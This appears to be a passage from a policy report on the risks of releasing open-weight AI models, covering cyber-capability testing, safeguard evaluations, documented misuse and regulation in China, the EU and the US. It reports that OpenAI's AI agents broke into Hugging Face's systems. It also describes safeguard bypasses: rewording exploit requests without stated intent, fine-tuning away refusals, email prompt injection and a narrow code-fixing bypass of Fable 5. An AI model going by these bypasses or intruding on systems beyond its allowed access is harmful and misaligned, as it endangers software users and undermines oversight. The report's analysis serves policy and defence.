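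The release also falls short as an example of staged access. Casper and colleagues value staging because it lets a developer watch how people use a model and change its plans before publishing the weights. Z.AI announced at the start that it would publish the weights in two weeks, before it knew what its partners would find. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they cite the company's statement of 14 August, which is evidence of the plan and not of whether Z.AI carried it out. Tse and colleagues also don't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, and the model card has no results for a deliberately harmful version.

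There is still a reasonable case for the release. The full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most heavily compressed version needs 217, too much for ordinary computers. Cornelißen argues that an attacker who can afford the hardware could also have paid for a commercial service. The release may make a bigger difference to defenders. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model had refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. If the maintainer ran the model on their own machine, no provider could block such work. But this freedom also helps attackers whom a commercial service would have blocked or banned, so cheap access to those services only partly answers the concern.

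### Which developers have held weights back

Several companies that built their reputation on open models have kept some of their best ones private. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, from mid-2026, ranks eight developers' leading models and marks only those of Moonshot AI and Z.AI as open-weight, not Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Alibaba then changed course and published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, which surprised Brand and Lambert.

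Keeping weights private also protects a company's income, so it isn't proof of caution. The company's motive is clearer when it restricts the hosted model as well, because it loses customers by doing so. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, it gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had about four months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights made comparable abilities available to everyone.

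Governments may also decide for developers whether to release weights. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. CNAS also sees draft Chinese export controls as a possible turn away from the country's long support for open weights.

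### What a public developer could promise

Before testing begins, a public developer could commit to stopping the release if the tests produce a specified result. Companies can make the same promise, but they lose customers when they delay, and they can usually rewrite their own policies. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not require it to publish one. A parliament or research council could write the stopping rule into a public developer's funding agreement, so that its managers couldn't drop the rule unnoticed.

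The developer could also let outsiders run the worst-case test. A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute has skills that most universities lack, and it gains nothing from sales of the model. The public could see the main results and the reasons for the decision, while the institute withheld details that would help an attacker. During a staged release, the developer could choose its first users by public need, including hospitals and volunteer software maintainers who could never become profitable customers.

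Public developers have their own reasons to publish too soon. A government that has paid for a national model will want to present it, and a team with money for only one large training run will be reluctant to withhold the result. Fully open projects also publish their training data and code, which let anyone with enough computing power build a similar model. Withholding only the weights would therefore do little to stop a well-funded group. A fully open project should explain from the start that the release of its weights, data and code depends on the test results.

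A stopping rule would probably change nothing for Apertus at present. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models far less capable than the leading ones, and Apertus is one of these. Its developers could therefore adopt a rule now without giving up much, before they have a model that they badly want to release and that might fail the test.

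## What is known about harm from models without safeguards

Publishing a model's weights does harm only to the extent that it lets people do damage they could not have done with existing tools and models. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. An altered copy of Apertus that writes scam emails adds almost none, because many stronger models will also write them. A model that can break into a web browser on its own may add a great deal.

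### How to estimate marginal risk

An estimate has four steps:

1. Define the threat, including who the attacker is and what they want. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to test. "A criminal with little skill who steals passwords from people browsing the web" is narrow enough.
2. Establish the baseline, which is what that person could already do with search engines, ordinary software, hired help and existing AI models.
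3. Measure the added ability, by comparing the attacker's success, time and costs with and without the new model.
4. Take account of defences, which determine how many attempts end in harm.

Expected harm can then be written as

H = N × s × D

where N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed and D is the average damage from a success. Marginal risk is H with the release minus H without it.

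When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix appears in the public code before the update reaches users. Anyone who studies the fix can work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for an unsophisticated hacker.

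GLM-5.3 built web pages that steal a file from the computer of anyone who opens them. Such attacks used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at about $1,000 in computing for each version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In one attempt, Firefox's defences stopped the model's first exploit, but it added further stages until the attack worked. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them.

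The baseline is the weakest part of this estimate, because Ament and colleagues describe it in general terms without giving a figure. The $1,000 also excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing might pay much more for the first success. The experiment used hosted copies of GLM-5.3, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

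How much harm a model's release adds depends partly on defences, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 20 groups could attempt this attack without GLM-5.3, each with a 10% chance of success before the update arrived. On average, two would succeed. If the model raised the number of groups to 200, 20 would succeed, so the release would add 18 successful attacks. If Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped its fixes fast enough to cut the chance to 1%, the average would be 2 successful attacks with the model and 0.2 without it, so the release would add only 1.8.

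### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

People who argue that marginal risk is low most often say that open-weight models are too weak to matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this for computer security in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open model with the closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

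AISI tested the models in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were meant for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest for an expert with over ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model tried it ten times.

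GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, trailed by four months on the short tasks and by just under seven months on the ranges. AISI's estimate of "4 to 7 months" combines these two results and is not a margin of error. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because the test used few ranges and because a model can get stuck on one because it plans poorly, not only because it hacks poorly. In 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

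The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Epoch AI has separate estimates for hacking, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and for general ability. The newest figure is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers three new ranges with stronger security.

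| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
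| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months, or 5 to the weights |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Leading open models since January 2026 | Best closed models of the time | 4 months on average |

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a range cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The ranges are easier than real networks in some respects, since nobody defends them and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so its results probably underestimate their abilities slightly.

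The evidence on biology is much less direct. In a wider review of AI trends, AISI found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It also cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. But that lag is for general performance, and AISI warns that its own hacking results can't be extended to other fields. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 doesn't show how far open models lag in biology either, because it measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A reasonable guess is that open-weight models are less than a year behind in biology too.

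### What a lag of a few months is worth

If open models trail by five months, they can do today what the best closed models could do five months ago. A steady lag therefore only delays when open models reach a given level of danger, and a shrinking lag shortens that delay.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models show how quickly a reassuring test result can become outdated. In July 2026, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 exploit-writing tasks, the model never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Open models were clearly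 weaker at hacking that month, but by November people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches the hacking ability of a model that Anthropic had offered only to vetted customers. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

A model can be too weak to matter at a given time, as Apertus still is, but that is a poor reason for a public developer to assume that its next model will also be harmless.

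The lag gives defenders with access to closed models time to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Defenders without access get no head start. How much the head start helps depends on how long the whole repair process takes. Suppose defenders need 60 days to find a group of flaws, 45 to write and test the fixes, and 30 to get them onto most users' machines, or 135 days in all. A five-month lag would leave about two weeks to spare, but a four-month lag would give attackers a capable model about two weeks before the repairs were complete. Anthropic's partners made a real gain by finding 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, but users aren't protected from a flaw until they have the fix.

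### What governments found when they tested the safeguards

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that had a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added well-known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit step by step but stated no bad intent. The refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the model is asked to build. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop exploit development either, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

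In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers without any, so the comparison is a little unfair to its developer, Z.AI, though it fairly describes what people get when they download the model. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only different wordings and did not alter the weights to remove refusals. TamperBench showed that removing them this way takes little effort.

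An AI agent that reads email can follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a message. None of the publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. New attacks took longer to succeed against it than against other open-weight models, though not as long as against the American models.

Chinese models also have restraints that Western services lack. In an earlier test, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A model can therefore be strict about politics in one language while being lax about hacking in all of them, so its safeguards can't be rated as simply strong or weak overall.

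All of these tests measure ability or willingness, and nobody was attacked in any of them. Evidence of actual harm has to come from investigations outside the laboratory.

### Where the harm is documented

The clearest evidence concerns images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and analysts placed 65% of them in the most extreme legal category. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate nearly tripled.

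These counts do not measure how much such material exists. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that the video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The charity's totals suggest that such factors can have a large effect. If all the figures use the same definitions, the number of still images counted must have fallen by about a third in 2025, before rising sharply in 2026, yet it seems unlikely that offenders made fewer images in 2025. But changes in search habits seem unlikely to explain the jump from 13 videos to 3,443, and the charity notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in the same year.

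IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that people can fine-tune image models on photographs of real abuse, which makes victims of the same children again. This method requires changing a model's weights, and no company can check the training material once the model is on the offender's own computer. Analysts have counted AI-generated abuse images, but the published counts don't show which model made each one, so the share that came from altered open models is unknown.

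Crime with altered text models is much harder to document than crime with image models. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and an analyst who finds one can often tell that a machine made it. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it, and the victim has no reason to care which one did. Casper and colleagues reported that people have made thousands of text models with their refusals removed, but downloading one is not a crime, and many users may only want fiction or frank answers. The Chinese air-defence software that Anthropic came across ran on a second model in a private network, and it is known only because its developer also used Claude.

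### Evidence on the other side

Much of the best-documented misuse of text models has taken place on commercial services with all their safeguards on. The dating fraud that reached at least 25,000 people used Claude, as did the biology work that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Safeguards on the leading services reduce misuse but don't prevent all of it, so the fair comparison for an open model is a service whose safeguards sometimes fail.

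Defenders gain from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. The article also quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, who thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, has engineers who can set up such a defence overnight.

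Other gains are less dramatic. Aspen Digital cites tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 performed well compared with leading closed models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to a model's weights. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest versions relied on an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

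In their tests of GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models, neither AISI nor CAISI attributes a large real-world attack to any of these models. The case for serious marginal risk from text models therefore rests mainly on tests of what the models can do, and the documented harm is small by comparison.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

Companies find misuse by searching their own records, and some publish what they find. Nobody holds such records for a downloaded model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee wants the United States to build a competing model, so it has reasons to stress the danger, but it is very likely right on this point. This biases the public record, because a carefully monitored service will appear to have more misuse than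 a model that nobody monitors.

A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let p be the probability, before looking at any reports, that a serious criminal operation is using a given model, and let d be the chance that somebody would detect and report it. If no report appears, the probability falls to

(1 − d) × p / (1 − d × p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has caused harm, before considering whether any has been reported. For a hosted service where harm would be reported 80% of the time, a lack of reports lowers that chance to about 17%. For a downloaded model whose harm would be reported only 10% of the time, it lowers the chance only to about 47%, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence against harm.

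Some harms would come to light whichever model the attacker used. A long blackout or an engineered epidemic would be obvious, and police who seize a criminal's computer can see what is on it. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that open models have not yet caused a disaster on that scale. But the weights of stronger models have been public only briefly, GLM-5.3's since August 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's since November, and years of experience with weaker models can't show what people will do with these.

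### Protections that do not depend on the model

If anyone can remove a model's safeguards, it makes sense to strengthen protections at the points where an attacker needs something other than the model. These protections work equally well whether the attacker uses an open model, a commercial one or no AI at all.

Websites are one place to limit this harm, because an offender who has made an abuse image usually needs somewhere to share it. In hash matching, a site computes a short digital fingerprint of each uploaded file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is extending hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. Matching limits how far a known image spreads, but a newly generated image isn't on the list until someone finds it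 and adds its fingerprint, and a model can produce new images faster than analysts can list them. Sites that host models can also take down versions that have been altered to produce abuse images.

In biology, the attacker needs physical material. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code will probably have to order pieces of DNA from a company that makes them. The company can screen the order by comparing it with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. A model's advice is of little use to a person who can't get the DNA. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies, or alter a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known dangerous one. Screening also does nothing about dangerous samples already in laboratories.

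The main protection for software is to fix flaws quickly, and the Firefox experiment suggests that developers now release fixes too slowly. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week. If developers published fixes evenly through the week and shipped each one in the next update, about five in seven would be public for more than two days before users could install them. GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to the public release sooner.

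Keeping source code secret also has limits, because an attacker can compare a program before and after an update and work out what changed. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, and Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to make the threat worse. Users who delay installing an update would then be exposed from the day it appears, whether or not the software is open source.

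## What governments require of AI models and services

A company can drop its own safeguards unless a government requires them. China, the European Union and the United States all have rules or official procedures for AI models. These differ in who must comply, what a model must not do and how compliance is checked, and none provides a good way to control model weights that are already public.

### China's tests for public services

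China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, sound or video, including companies that sell access through an API. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Özcan and colleagues note that the Measures cover both open and closed models, but the duties fall on services. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs the model at home isn't providing a service, so the Measures don't impose any duties on that person.

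Under Article 4, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or spreads obscenity. They must also act against discrimination and make their output more accurate. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

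In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that turned these broad duties into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups. A national standard that builds on it, GB/T 45654-2025, came into force on 1 November 2025.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, damaging the country's image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
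| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, reputation or privacy |
| Unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | Serious scientific errors in a medical or counselling tool |

The provider has to write three sets of questions and test the service on samples from each:

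- At least 2,000 questions cover all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- At least 500 questions, on the first two groups of risks, are ones the service should refuse. Testers draw at least 300, and the service must refuse at least 95%.
- At least 500 questions touch on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, but are ones the service should answer. Testers draw at least 300, and the service may refuse no more than 5%.

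With the smallest samples allowed, a service passes if it refuses at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions stops a provider from passing by blocking every mention of politics. This 5% limit isn't comparable to the 0.05% of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons filter flagged, because the Chinese questions are deliberately close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden.

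With samples this small, a service can pass by chance. One that would refuse 93% of all forbidden questions falls short of the standard but would still pass on about one random sample in ten. The provider may carry out the assessment itself and could draw another sample if the service fails, although the regulator's own checks during filing reduce that risk.

The 2024 document covers nearly every layer of restraint in a commercial service. Developers must reject a source of training data if a sample contains more than 5% illegal or harmful material. Providers must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords on the server. They must also act against users who enter illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their access.

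Dangerous capabilities get far less attention. The document tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these. A model could do well on all three sets of questions and still write working exploits on request. Özcan and colleagues likewise find that the 2023 Measures concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

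### How much political restraint travels with the weights

A Chinese provider can meet these rules by training the model to refuse, by filtering its answers on the server, or both. A downloaded copy keeps the training but not the server's filter, so comparing it with the hosted model helps to show whether a restraint comes from the training or the filter.

The magazine WIRED made this comparison with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its reporters asked the model politically sensitive questions in DeepSeek's app, on an American hosting service and on their own computer. When they asked the app how China treats journalists who cover sensitive topics, the model began a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention. The app then deleted the answer and displayed an apology. This filter was part of DeepSeek's service and was absent from the other two settings.

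Outside the app, R1 still tended to favour the Chinese government's position. In one case, its written reasoning included a reminder to stress the Communist Party's leadership and avoid sensitive events. WIRED's test shows that both the app and the model contributed to the restraint, but it included too few questions to measure how much came from each.

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity showed that a developer can remove the political restraint through further training. It released R1 1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts, far more than the ten examples that can stop a model from refusing. It needed more because it wanted accurate answers, and a model that no longer refuses may still repeat the Chinese government's account, which it learned in training.

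CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking also found heavier censorship when questions were asked in Chinese. One plausible explanation is that developers concentrate on the language that the regulator and the Chinese public will use. A European library that tested such a model only in English could therefore miss a restraint that its Chinese-speaking readers would encounter.

Many people outside China use Chinese models that still have their political training. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. No law outside China required this training, and users who dislike it can choose another model or a retrained copy. But they have to notice it first, which is harder when the model gives a slanted answer than when it refuses to answer.

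### What the European Union asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It contains no list of topics that such a model must refuse. Under Article 53, a developer has to:

- keep technical documentation about the model and its testing, which the authorities can request;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
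- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or impose conditions on services above a certain size. Apertus, which has an Apache licence, appears to qualify. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because its licence has a clause on large hosting companies.

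The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model of the same size would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

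Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. They must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

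The Code comes close to accepting that one safeguard of commercial services, monitoring after release, can't carry over to open weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges how difficult such monitoring is and encourages developers to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. Of the two best-known Western developers of open weights at the time, the French company Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but can choose another way to show that it does.

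The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though only a company with a hosted model can fully obey a recall.

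People who strip a model's safeguards mostly fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The main attack in "Deep Ignorance" used 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, or about 0.06%, so it would have to be about 600 times as large to count. The person could still break other laws by using the altered model, but European AI regulators would have to find them among everyone who had downloaded the original.

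### The American order and its unpublished framework

American policy has concentrated on hacking. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

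The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The two can then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals and utilities can strengthen their defences early. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model.

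Under these terms, the test covers only a model's cyber capabilities, so its political opinions, sexual fiction, honesty and skill in biology are irrelevant. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That applies to attackers using any model, including a downloaded one, but only after someone has committed a crime.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Public information about how the framework treats open weights comes from two news reports, both based on unnamed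 sources.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models made by American companies. It asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, Politico, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models in general. The difference between the two accounts has little practical effect, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.AI were unlikely to join a voluntary arrangement aimed at leading American companies.

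The exemption may exist because open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and because the US government wants American developers to compete with China's. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But open models are now only months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The exemption also covers releases that nobody can undo, which weakens the framework if its aim is to prevent dangerous releases.

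Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a similar case. It argues that safeguards on open models are worthwhile even though people can remove them, because customers can also fine-tune closed models until their safety features fail. Compulsory reviews would need a ban on models that fail them. The article quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

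Peng's objection is persuasive for weights that are already public, but much weaker for a review before publication, when the developer has the only copy and can still decide not to release it. But a purely American review would not cover Chinese developers.

Companies face pressure to take part in the scheme even though it is voluntary. Ramkumar reports that executives think it is risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns emerge later, and that OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework. Companies and the White House may disagree about which models count as state-of-the-art.

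Smaller developers have less chance to learn what the AI review framework requires. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. A public university that wanted to test its model against the same standard would have no published criteria to use.

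Congress may replace the voluntary scheme. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more proposals that had appeared by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strictest, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

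Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, American practice has moved far from Section 3(c). They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Why Anthropic took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, the government issued a separate directive telling Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included the company's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

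The directive came from the Commerce Department. It did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a US official confirmed the directive, and describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

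The government's reason is less certain. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

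Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, but its explanation of the motive fits what happened next, because Fable 5 returned with a new classifier aimed at this technique. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began returning the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

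The central disagreement is over how much a narrow bypass should count. Anthropic had told the public at launch that no company could prevent every bypass. It aimed to make successful ones narrow or difficult, and to catch them through monitoring. The company argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. In the government's favour, the episode ended with a stronger filter. However, a service with hundreds of millions of users was unavailable for more than two weeks, and there was no published standard that Anthropic could have tried to meet beforehand.

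### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rules allowed this use. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which military uses the models enabled.

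American export law also covers some transfers inside the country. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. This applies only if the company "releases" the technology, for example by handing over source code. A Fable user receives answers to questions but never sees the weights. The department's rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not a release.

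The government's best reply rests on distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of Fable, access to the service begins to resemble access to the technology. The Harvard essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat showing the program to a foreigner as an export. Copying a model is equally laborious, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

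Another argument, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled, because export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. According to the analysis in Lawfare, this could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers. Rozenshtein's theory fits the wording of the law more easily, but the Commerce letter restricted the models as a whole and mentioned no particular answers.

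The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. It argues, among other things, that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some kinds of trade restriction. If access counts as an export, the government can cut off foreigners' access to any American-hosted model, not only Anthropic's, by sending a letter. That includes a model that a public university offers to researchers abroad.

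### What export controls can do about published weights

Anthropic could obey because every request to Fable passed through servers it controlled. If the Commerce Department had sent OpenAI the same letter about gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have removed its own copy of the files and asked hosting sites to do the same, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

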